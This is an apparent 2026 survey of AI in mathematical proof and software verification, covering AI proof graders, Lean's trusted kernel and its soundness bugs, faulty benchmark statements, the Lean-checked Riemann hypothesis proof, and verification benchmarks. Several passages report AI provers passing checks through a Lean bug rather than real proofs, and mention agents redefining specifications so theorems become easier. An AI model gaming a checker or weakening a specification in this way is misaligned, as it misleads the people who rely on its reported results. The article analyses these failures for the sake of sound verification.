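2. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct.
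3. Another call to the model reviews the objections and discards those that are too minor to matter.
4. The whole process can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In one Olympiad solution, an early step proved that a set of numbers never contains both *d* and −*d*. A later step treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. This mistake is easy to miss in a long proof, but the module placed the earlier conclusion next to the argument that misused it, and the verifier caught it.

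Checking short modules should help with long proofs, because the amount of text the verifier reads at once no longer grows with the proof. But rewriting the proof into modules can introduce new mistakes, and no proof checker guarantees the verdict. Extra runs of the verifier can only add objections, so they catch more errors but also reject more correct steps.

Barkallah and colleagues tested a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, as a verifier on contest proofs and research papers. The contest collection had 200 AI-written proofs in which experts had marked every wrong step. After eight runs, the verifier had found around 90% of the errors, with or without pseudo-formalisation. The research collection, ArxivMathGradingBench, had 100 papers whose authors had later corrected at least one specific result. There, the verifier found roughly 60% of the known errors after eight runs with either method, though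 it found more with pseudo-formalisation.

The verifier raised several other objections per paper, so missing the known error in this test isn't quite the same as accepting the paper. Some of those objections may have been genuine errors that the authors never reported. Still, an author who received the list would have to work through several doubtful objections without finding the known mistake.

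### Grading the First Proof solutions

FirstProofGradingBench uses the referees' reports from June, which explain what is wrong with each proof as well as where. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 solutions on which the referees agreed. Thirteen contained a total of 24 errors, and three were correct. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors in one reading of each proof and 66% with pseudo-formalisation. Further runs raised the pseudo-formalisation figure to 71% but barely changed the other. About three quarters of the model's objections matched an error the referees had reported.

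The verifier missed 46% of the errors but probably accepted a smaller share of the flawed proofs, because a proof with two errors fails if the verifier finds either one. However, the researchers kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, and borderline proofs would probably be harder to judge. The sample also had only three correct proofs, far too few to show how often the verifier rejects correct ones.

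Schmitt and colleagues report that, in the same round, ProofCouncil's built-in critic accepted a wrong proof for a problem about matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independence. It also rejected every version of an answer to a probability problem, though the referees judged the answer correct up to minor revisions. On a third problem, a critic that had followed the proof through earlier drafts accepted it seven times, while a critic with no memory of those drafts rejected it each time. The referees agreed that the proof was incomplete.

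### How LemmaBench's judges compare with people

*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) avoids the cost of referees by using a model to judge proofs. A program takes lemmas from newly posted papers and adds the definitions needed to understand them, and then a model tries to prove each lemma. The collection can grow every week, so the problems can be newer than the models' training data.

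In the first round, in September 2025, expert mathematicians reviewed 44 of the proofs that model judges had accepted as correct. They agreed with 83% of GPT-5's acceptances, 80% of DeepSeek-R1's and 67% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The judges may have been quite good at rejecting wrong proofs despite these percentages. GPT-5 accepted 12.3% of its own proofs. If 17% of those were wrong, then about 2.1% of all its proofs were both wrong and accepted. Unless it also rejected many correct proofs, it accepted only 2–3% of the wrong ones, a true negative rate of about 97%. About one in six accepted proofs would still be wrong because few of the proofs were correct to begin with.

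In Peyronnet and colleagues' April 2026 round, three model judges read the same GPT-5.5 proofs of 120 lemmas. GPT-5.5 accepted 40.8% of them, DeepSeek-R1 51.7% and Gemini 3.1 65.8%. The strictest and most lenient judges must have disagreed about at least 30 proofs, and one of the two was wrong each time. These results are less reassuring than the earlier September review, which Peyronnet and colleagues take as evidence that model judges are reliable. They also argue that evaluating a proof is usually easier for a model than producing one.

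Such disagreement also makes it hard to measure progress in solving lemmas. By the strictest judge's count, the best model solved 12.3% of them in the first round, 29.6% in February 2026 and 40.8% in April. The rise is probably real, but both the judge and the lemmas changed, and the human review covers only the first round.

### Five errors in a few dozen papers

Some mathematicians already use AI to check published work. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes running a few dozen published papers through AI systems. The systems reported mistakes in five papers, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five reports. Some involved counterexamples to theorems as stated.

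One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of one theorem described some functions incorrectly, but judged that the theorem still held. A co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier, but the model had no access to that finding.

A reported mistake is quick to verify, like the software bugs that Leike describes. A mathematician can check a counterexample in minutes, whereas confirming that every proof in a paper is correct could take weeks.

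All five reports were correct, which is encouraging, but a system whose reports were right only half the time would still get five out of five about once in 32 tries. The count also leaves out any errors that the AI systems missed. Castillo-Ramirez would have seen the same five reports whether the papers contained only those five errors or 15 more that the systems missed, and warns that a paper isn't necessarily correct when the AI finds no errors.

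Estimating how many errors a system misses requires knowing where the errors are, so the grading benchmarks rely on planted errors, authors' corrections and referees' reports. Even these sources are incomplete, since all five mistakes that Castillo-Ramirez confirmed were in published papers.

### Whether grading has kept up with solving

The ability to solve contest problems has generalised well to research problems with known short proofs. Ganguly and colleagues' system proved nearly every contest problem it tried, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten research problems from a single prompt. This ability has generalised less reliably to open problems, where reported success rates range from zero to 45%, depending on the model and the choice of problems.

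The clearest comparison for grading comes from the small verifier, which found around 90% of the errors in contest proofs but only about 60% of the known errors in research papers. Longer texts and less complete labels may explain part of that drop. The grading tests used older models than the October solving tests, so they probably understate how well current models grade. In June, when GPT-5.5 was current, its Pro version solved about half of the First Proof problems, and GPT-5.5 found about half of the errors in other systems' solutions. Those percentages measure different things, but neither skill was close to its contest level.

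Imperfect grading can still improve solving. ProofCouncil beat its main underlying model in both June and October, and its critic blocked several wrong proofs. ProofCouncil also consulted other models and ran calculations, so the critic wasn't the only difference between the two.

After the June round, Schmitt and colleagues again gave GPT-5.5 Pro the matroid proof that the critic had wrongly accepted, with no other material. The model identified roughly the right weak point but recommended only minor revisions. Given the human solution, it changed its verdict to major revisions. Given the referees' reports, its review agreed that the central claim had no proof. The later verdicts depended on material that a mathematician checking a new theorem would not have.

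## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Models that grade prose proofs miss errors partly because prose leaves many small steps for the reader to fill in. A formal proof contains every step, so a proof checker never has to decide which ones are routine. Until recently, writing a formal proof took enormous effort. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. This was autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language.

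### How a proof checker works

Suppose a proof has established that every multiple of 4 is even and that *n* is a multiple of 4, and its next line is "*n* is even". The checker has a rule that allows this conclusion from two facts of that form, so it accepts the line. If the line were "*n* is a multiple of 8", no rule would allow it and the checker would reject the whole proof. A proof can also cite any theorem that has passed the same check. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, contains nearly 300,000 such theorems, according to Hales.

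Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean relies on a small trusted program called the kernel to check every proof. The rest of Lean is much larger and helps people and AI systems write proofs. A bug there should do no harm, because the kernel checks the resulting proofs.

The kernel checks only the proof itself, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess. A longer proof takes more computing time to check, but a correct kernel is no more likely to accept an error in it. A language model used as the checker would be less reliable on longer proofs, because it occasionally misjudges a step.

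The kernel's rules could in principle contradict each other. Hales points to translations between Lean's kind of logic and set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) gives the known result that Lean's logic is free of contradictions if and only if standard set theory is too, when extended with an axiom that certain very large infinite sets exist. Few mathematicians worry about that axiom.

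### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

A proof checker removes invalid steps as a source of error and leaves other sources in place. In November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. They appear in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
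2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement, rather than a different one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean looks right but lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because a false statement can be well formed.

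That mistake would be discovered as soon as somebody tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because a valid proof exists and the checker will accept it. For example, the formal version of Paul Erdős's problem 124 was weaker than he had intended, and nobody noticed until an AI system found a trivial proof of it (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*).

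Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to match the paper's main theorem. About 290 of the results that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with Lean code, but for around 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI said only that the code went with the papers, so a reader who assumed that it proved their main theorems would sometimes have been wrong.

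### Long statements and long proofs

Anyone who knows Lean can spot the error in the two-line Fermat statement, but the statements of some theorems depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib contains. All of those lines are there only to state the conjecture, which nobody has proved.

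The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of it in October 2026. What the theorem means depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard writes in the Xena post that he has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully, and that the strongest evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's code proves it.

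A machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups can provide some evidence that the definitions it relies on are correct. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no valid proof. But this only rules out errors that make the statement false. A definition so broad that it let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove.

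Long proofs are mainly a problem for computers. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's machine quickly ran out of memory trying to compile it. Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which compiled it. Buzzard had also isolated the code from the rest of the machine, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. Projects are still getting larger. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026), who created Lean, mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says that the present way of running outside checkers won't scale that far.

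The work left for humans depends on the length of the statement and hardly at all on the length of the proof. A 13-million-line proof of a two-line statement can be easier to trust than a short proof of a statement that takes 10,000 lines to define.

### Faulty statements in benchmarks

Benchmarks for formal proof contain hundreds or thousands of statements, which few people read closely. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, a program could confirm a serious fault, such as a counterexample to the statement or contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a theorem that starts from them is trivially true.

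The audit counted variants of the same benchmark separately, so these numbers are not error rates. Half of the 398 confirmed faults were unsound axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so if a benchmark file introduces a claim as an axiom, a system can "prove" the claim by citing that axiom.

Many of the other warnings concern arithmetic. Lean requires every operation to return a value, so dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, and subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers also gives 0. These conventions are convenient and do not make Lean inconsistent, but they can change what a statement means in ways that are easy to miss.

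Faulty statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written and corrected them by hand. Two proving systems had solved none of the originals, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the scores. The audit covered five benchmarks, but not PutnamBench, which Ganguly and colleagues' system nearly completed.

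Language models are not yet much help in finding mistranslations. On 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were right. It must have raised a false alarm in roughly half the cases where the fault it was looking for was absent. Both models tested were much better at noticing missing conditions than wrong translations of the mathematics itself.

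### The bug in Lean's kernel

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture states that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1, whatever the starting number. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof even though it was wrong.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean's kernel checked definitions of new kinds of mathematical objects. The kernel sometimes builds an auxiliary definition from the original one. In certain nested cases, the kernel dropped part of the original without checking it, and an invalid expression hidden there led to a contradiction. A checker that accepts one contradiction can be made to accept anything, including both a proof and a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's developers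 pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug. De Moura describes it as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

More worryingly, a second checker, nanoda, had also passed the disproof. Nanoda's author wrote it independently and in another programming language so that it would be unlikely to share a bug with the kernel. The disproof instead used one bug in the kernel and an unrelated one in a week-old version of nanoda, which its developers had just fixed. Two independent checkers protect well against accidents, but less well against a proof built to get past both.

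In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson, who works on a rival system, doubts that outside checkers are worth the trouble. Paulson knows of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had let through, and compares the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down too. Two days later, de Moura reported that OpenAI had used an AI system to find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that the outside checker nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's remark may still have been accurate, since nobody had used those bugs to publish a false theorem, but nanoda's results are good evidence that a second checker can help. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed fixes for three more bugs of this kind, again found with AI.

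Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe something close to it. A bug outside the kernel in older versions of Lean let one command report success without a kernel-checked proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, including two on PutnamBench. A system rewarded in training for passing the checker may well find such a shortcut without anything resembling an intention to cheat.

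Lean's developers responded with a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both under Breitner's close supervision. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, guards against bugs in the software that runs con-leche. De Moura acknowledges that this still requires trusting the official kernel, which checked con-leche's proof, and the consistency of set theory, which the proof assumes. Still, a false theorem would now get through only if several unrelated things went wrong together.

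### How mathematicians confirmed the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that wherever this function equals zero, the real part of its input is 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

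The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct after going through all four of Buzzard's questions.

Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces this statement, and the whole condition fits on one line. The condition writes the trivial zeros as −2(*n* + 1), because *n* can be zero, and excludes the input 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Lean has to assign it a value.

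**The code.** Dozens of people compiled all 175,187 files without errors.

Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland found that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, so nobody had altered the definition of the zeta function. The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

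Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The checker con-leche processed about 1.5 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes on a large computer. The slightly older version of con-leche that came with Lean had given no verdict because it didn't support one of the definitions. These checks used an exported copy of the proof, which hidden malicious code could not affect.

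Five days later, a group at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted this version too.

This is about as good as evidence in mathematics gets, and it took a day. No team of referees could have read 17 million lines. But the hypothesis was an ideal case. Its statement was short, it used definitions that people had examined before anyone had a proof, and many mathematicians wanted to know the answer. Hardly any of OpenAI's October results will have dozens of volunteers compiling the code.

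### Whether the accompanying text is correct

AI companies often publish a formal proof alongside an ordinary paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why the accompanying paper can be wrong even if Lean accepts the formal proof.

In one test, ChatGPT was given a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, along with a wrong proof. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original equals 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean's check therefore confirmed the theorem but not the written proof, which was still wrong.

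The usual procedure for formalising a written proof encourages the model to depart from the text. The model translates the proof into Lean, Lean checks the result, and if the check fails, the model revises its translation. The loop stops at any valid proof of the theorem, whether or not it follows the text. If the text contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow under an outside force can break down in finite time, and published a paper and a Lean version. One lemma in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the function it came from. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. For a pressure estimate,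 the code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different method.

These differences do not cast doubt on the main theorem, because the Lean proof evidently works with the weaker lemma. But the paper still needs a referee, because anyone who wants to use the *m* + 4 estimate in new work can't rely on Lean's check of the theorem. The differences don't show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues are careful not to claim that it is.

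Translating a whole text faithfully is much harder than finding some proof of its main theorem. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had autoformalised large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks, which Hales lists among the milestones of the year. However, one Lean user examined a book for which Meta had reported 56% of the target statements as formalised and could not find a single accurate one. Another found that the results proved from an algebraic geometry book were exactly the ones already in Mathlib. These comments cover only individual books, but Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check the translations.

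Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example is a text that defines a number as the smallest *n* for which some equation has no whole-number solution. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, no such number exists and the text makes no sense. Lean can hide this problem by supplying zero as a default value and then accepting statements about the nonexistent number. No program can always tell whether such a number exists, so none can always tell whether the text has a faithful translation.

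The theorem is correct, but it is a poor guide to everyday practice. It rules out a translator, human or machine, that handles every possible text, but one that declined doubtful cases could still be very useful. The theorem also doesn't show how often mistranslations occur in ordinary papers. The textbooks and the benchmark audit are better evidence that they are common.

### Proof as a social process

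Some critics object to more than the translation. In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply the argument to OpenAI's October release, which they call industrial pollution. They object to automated proof on three grounds: specification, regress and utility.

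The worry about specification has held up well. A checker can't determine whether a statement is the one we meant to prove, and the 38 papers whose Lean code leaves out the main theorem show that this problem occurs in practice.

Regress is the question of who checks the checker. The Collatz episode shows that this question is also fair, though the answer is much better than it was in July. Mathematicians who referee prose proofs also make mistakes, and nobody has proved their reasoning consistent.

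Specialists accepted the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem within a day, before anyone had absorbed the proof, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the 1979 thesis. But people still did much of the work. The social process had shifted from the proof itself to vetting the statement, compiling the code, writing the checkers and comparing results in public.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician who believes results verified in Lean, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing them is basically an appeal to authority. That is true for most readers, but they also take published theorems on authority, and anyone with a large enough computer can test a result verified in Lean.

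The complaint about utility is harder to answer, because mathematicians want a proof to explain why a theorem is true and to supply methods for other problems. Alpöge calls the argument "incredibly long at the moment" and intends to write it up properly. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from 13 assumptions but doesn't yet fully prove any of them.

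## Proving real software correct

Engineers who want to prove a program correct usually have to write the theorem themselves, and it often depends on data structures and rules that exist only in their project. Contest problems have neither complication, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a prover can verify working software. Provers trained on contest mathematics did badly when researchers tested them on software in early 2026. General-purpose models have since done much better, although most of the evidence concerns single theorems and short programs.

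### From a program to proof obligations

To prove a program correct, a tool first turns the program and its specification into proof obligations, which are logical statements that together imply that the program meets the specification. Loops cause most of the difficulty, because a loop can run any number of times and a proof can't go through each pass separately. The programmer or a model therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass.

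Suppose a program has to find the largest number in a list of *n* numbers, where *n* is at least 1. It sets *m* to the first number, then goes through the rest in order and replaces *m* whenever it meets a larger one. If *i* is how many numbers it has looked at so far, the loop runs as long as *i* is less than *n*. A suitable invariant is that *i* is at most *n* and *m* is the largest of the first *i* numbers. This gives four obligations:

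1. **The invariant holds at the start.** Here *i* is 1, and *m* is the only number the program has looked at.
2. **Each pass preserves it.** If *m* is the largest of the first *i* numbers, then after one more comparison it is the largest of the first *i* + 1.
3. **It implies the specification at the end.** The loop stops when *i* is no longer less than *n*. Since *i* is at most *n*, it equals *n*, so *m* is the largest number in the whole list.
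4. **The loop stops.** The difference *n* − *i* shrinks by one on every pass and can't fall below zero.

Proving all four obligations covers lists of every length. For a C program, the tool adds more obligations, such as showing that the program never reads memory outside the list.

Invariants are hard to find partly because a statement can be true in every run and still fail the second obligation. Suppose the program also stores the position *p* of the largest number so far, and compares each new number with the one at *p* instead of with *m*. *m* is always at least as large as every number so far. But that statement alone allows a state in which the program has read 3 and 7, *m* is 7, and *p* points to the 3. If the next number is 5, the program sets *m* to 5, which is less than 7. The program never reaches the state where *p* points to the 3 and *m* is 7, but the proof has to rule it out,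 so the invariant must also include the condition that *m* is the number at position *p*.

*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) describes a tool that tests a proposed invariant before anyone attempts a proof. It runs the program on random inputs, slightly alters the states the program reaches, and checks whether one more pass through the loop breaks the invariant.

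Software proofs also depend on many more definitions than contest proofs. Contest problems mostly use concepts that Mathlib already defines, while a theorem about a compiler depends on that project's own definition of its programming language, which depends on further definitions. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average theorem in its collection relies, directly or indirectly, on about 38 definitions and lemmas from its own project, compared with none for the average PutnamBench problem.

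### From contest problems to an operating system

Researchers have tested provers on benchmarks that vary widely in how close they are to practice. miniF2F, the furthest from practice, consists of olympiad-style mathematics problems and contains no programs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 99.6% on miniF2F for the specialised system Seed-Prover.

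DafnyBench has 782 programs in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier passes proof obligations to the solver Z3. The model gets the code and specification and fills in annotations such as loop invariants. Yao (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that Claude 3 Opus had the best score, 68%, when DafnyBench was released in 2024, and that later scores are substantially higher.

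The vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues requires models to write the program as well as the proof, and has more than 12,000 problems. When it was released in 2025, models solved 27% of the Lean problems.

*Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents *NTP4VC*, a collection closer to practice, with 600 obligations taken from projects that engineers had already verified. Half come from real C code, including parts of Linux and of Contiki, an operating system for small devices. The researchers removed the hints that engineers had added to break hard obligations into easier ones. They also chose the obligations so that a strong combination of automatic solvers could prove only 22% of them.

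Xin and colleagues built a test from 500 theorems in 23 Lean projects, on subjects such as compilers and cryptographic protocols, and left each theorem inside its project. In one version, the model received as much of the project as fit in its context window. In the other, it received only the definitions and lemmas relevant to the human proof.

seL4 is the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C and a proof of about 200,000 lines. The original proof took about 20 person-years. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, AutoReal-Prover, on existing seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 other theorems from the project.

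| Problems | Date | Model | Attempts per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, 423 Lean problems | May 2026 | GPT-5.4, without reasoning or search | 5 | 24.6% |
| The same 423 problems | May 2026 | GPT-5.4, with reasoning and search | One, with up to 50 calls to the model | 95.0% |
| NTP4VC, in Lean | January 2026 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 8 | 3.0% |
| VeriSoftBench, all 500, with the wider project | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 8, each with up to 3 repairs | 34.8% |
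| VeriSoftBench, an easier set of 100 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 8, each with up to 3 repairs | 65% |
| The same easier set | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Up to 8, each with up to 3 compilations | 99% to 100% |
| seL4, 660 theorems | February 2026 | AutoReal-Prover | 256 | 51.7% |

Proving half of the seL4 theorems is much less than doing half of the verification. The 341 successful proofs total only 670 steps, about two each, although one step can combine several methods. Zhang and colleagues also supplied the definitions and lemmas that the human proofs had used. Choosing which lemmas to state is a large part of the work, and people had already done it. With five attempts instead of 256, the model proved 37.1%. GPT-4 had earlier proved 27.1% of a different sample of seL4 theorems, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

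### Why contest provers did badly on software

Goedel-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, solved 88.1% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, but only 2.2% of Xu and colleagues' obligations with eight. It solved 5.6% of VeriSoftBench when given only the relevant definitions and lemmas. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, solved 41.0% with the same material, though it could also use error messages to repair its attempts.

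One proposed explanation is "tactical overfitting", a term from *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The paper's benchmark covers applied mathematics, where a model often has to construct something before proving anything about it. For example, it might have to give a formula for the point where a function is smallest and then prove it correct. General-purpose models consistently outperformed specialised provers. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on large numbers of proofs makes a model good at routine proof steps but worse at following instructions.

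Some of the failures on software fit this explanation. Xu and colleagues found that more than 64% of Goedel-Prover-V2's Lean proofs degenerated into repeated steps that achieved nothing. But VeriSoftBench requires only a proof, so difficulty with constructing solutions can't fully explain the failures there. Xin and colleagues say their experiment doesn't isolate the cause, which could also be the unfamiliar definitions, the long chains of dependencies or the limit of eight attempts.

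Other results suggest that the problem is more likely to be training on the wrong kind of proof than specialisation itself. Tested on 105 of the seL4 theorems, the model underlying AutoReal-Prover proved one. It proved six when given the relevant definitions and lemmas, and 57 when also trained on other seL4 proofs. The trained model also proved 53.9% of the theorems in three security-related projects outside seL4. Aristotle, another specialised system, solved 69 of the easier 100 VeriSoftBench tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 65.

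The language models in Xu and colleagues' experiment also did worse than older methods. Sledgehammer, a tool that calls ordinary logic solvers, proved 18% of the obligations in a single attempt, even though the researchers had chosen most of them because automatic solvers failed on them. No language model proved more than about 11.5% in eight attempts, and the one that came closest was using Sledgehammer. Bugs in the translation may have made some obligations impossible to prove, but that would have affected both kinds of prover.

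### What changed during 2026

Part of the improvement since then comes from changes in how researchers run the models. Yao first had GPT-5.4 answer without reasoning beforehand, and on each new attempt the model saw only its previous code and the error messages. It solved 24.6% of the 423 vericoding problems, barely more than the 22.5% that GPT-5 had solved in 2025. When Yao let GPT-5.4 reason, search Mathlib and see all its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3% with ten calls to the model and 95.0% with 50.

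Newer models can also solve nearly all of the easier part of VeriSoftBench. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) tested coding agents on this set of 100 tasks in October. Without any special proof tools, Claude Opus 5 solved 99 or 100, depending on how much effort it was allowed, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 or 97. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 67 in a different agent program, so the software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model.

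These 100 tasks are easier than the full benchmark because they come with helpful lemmas from earlier in the same file. Without those lemmas, Gemini 3 Pro's score on the set fell from 65% to 41%. Lwin did not run all 500 tasks. Under a stricter rule that allows only Lean's three standard axioms, the scores of 93 to 100 fall to between 82 and 89, partly because some of the projects' own lemmas rest on unfinished proofs.

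Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argues that frontier models crossed a threshold in formal proof in late 2025. Donaldson had moved from formal verification to software testing because verification didn't scale, but then completed a sizeable proof in Lean with help from AI, without having used the language before. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Donaldson credits with the change, solved only 23% to 31% of VeriSoftBench. Both observations can be right because a person who works with a model for weeks can steer it past obstacles that would make it fail a test allowing eight attempts.

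Whole projects are still harder than single theorems. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) required agents to write all the missing functions in 43 software projects and prove that they met a total of 2,705 specifications. In August, the best agent completed 27 projects, and no agent completed any of the ten hardest. Agents tended to work on each specification separately, but they needed to build a library of lemmas that many proofs could share.

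Writing the code as well as the proof sometimes helped an agent, because it could choose a simpler program that was easier to verify. On harder projects, though, changing one function often broke proofs elsewhere. Proving separate theorems doesn't test whether an agent can keep a whole project consistent.

### Organising a large proof

Wesselink and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 verify published algorithms, mostly about networks, in Dafny. By November 2026 they had complete proofs for 37, with more than 74,000 lines of code and 2,300 lemmas. Nineteen took about a day each. The slowest took 123 days, including long periods without progress.

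Researchers found that the main obstacle was often organising the proof rather than the mathematics. An automatic solver can fail even when it has every fact it needs, because irrelevant facts lead it to make too many useless deductions. In the proof of one network algorithm, the solver ran out of time on 36 proof obligations. The AI model hid most of the definitions from the solver and used small lemmas to supply only the facts needed at each point. This eliminated all 36 timeouts and reduced the solver's work by 93%.

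Solvers can also be sensitive to changes that have no logical effect. Donaldson notes that renaming a variable or reordering statements can make a working proof fail. This is a practical problem for software that changes often, and Amazon's engineers have reported that it delayed some of their releases. Even a proof that doesn't rely on such a solver can take a lot of work to maintain. Adding one feature to seL4 required about a person-year of new proof work. Language models may help a great deal with repairing broken proofs, since the work is tedious and has a clear test of success.

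Better organisation doesn't help when the claim is false. In seven cases, Wesselink and colleagues tried every technique for making the solver faster before they tested the statement itself, which turned out to be false each time.

Their results don't show how well the method would work on ordinary company code. The algorithms are well known, so descriptions of them were probably in the models' training data, and the work started from published descriptions instead of existing programs. People also supervised the models and sometimes suggested a new approach. There was no comparison with people doing the same work without AI.

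### Testing a specification

A stronger model or a better-organised proof does not guarantee that the specification is right. Suppose the specification for the maximum program requires only that the result is at least as large as every number in the list. A program that adds up the absolute values of the numbers provably meets this requirement, but it returns 15 instead of 7 for the list 3, 7, 5.

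The most direct safeguard is for people to read the specification. In Wesselink and colleagues' procedure, a person approves it before the proof begins, and a tool then prevents the model from changing it or any definition it depends on. Lwin's system includes a similar check, which guards against an agent redefining "is the greatest" to mean only "is in the list". With that change, a theorem about the greatest number would look the same but be much easier to prove.

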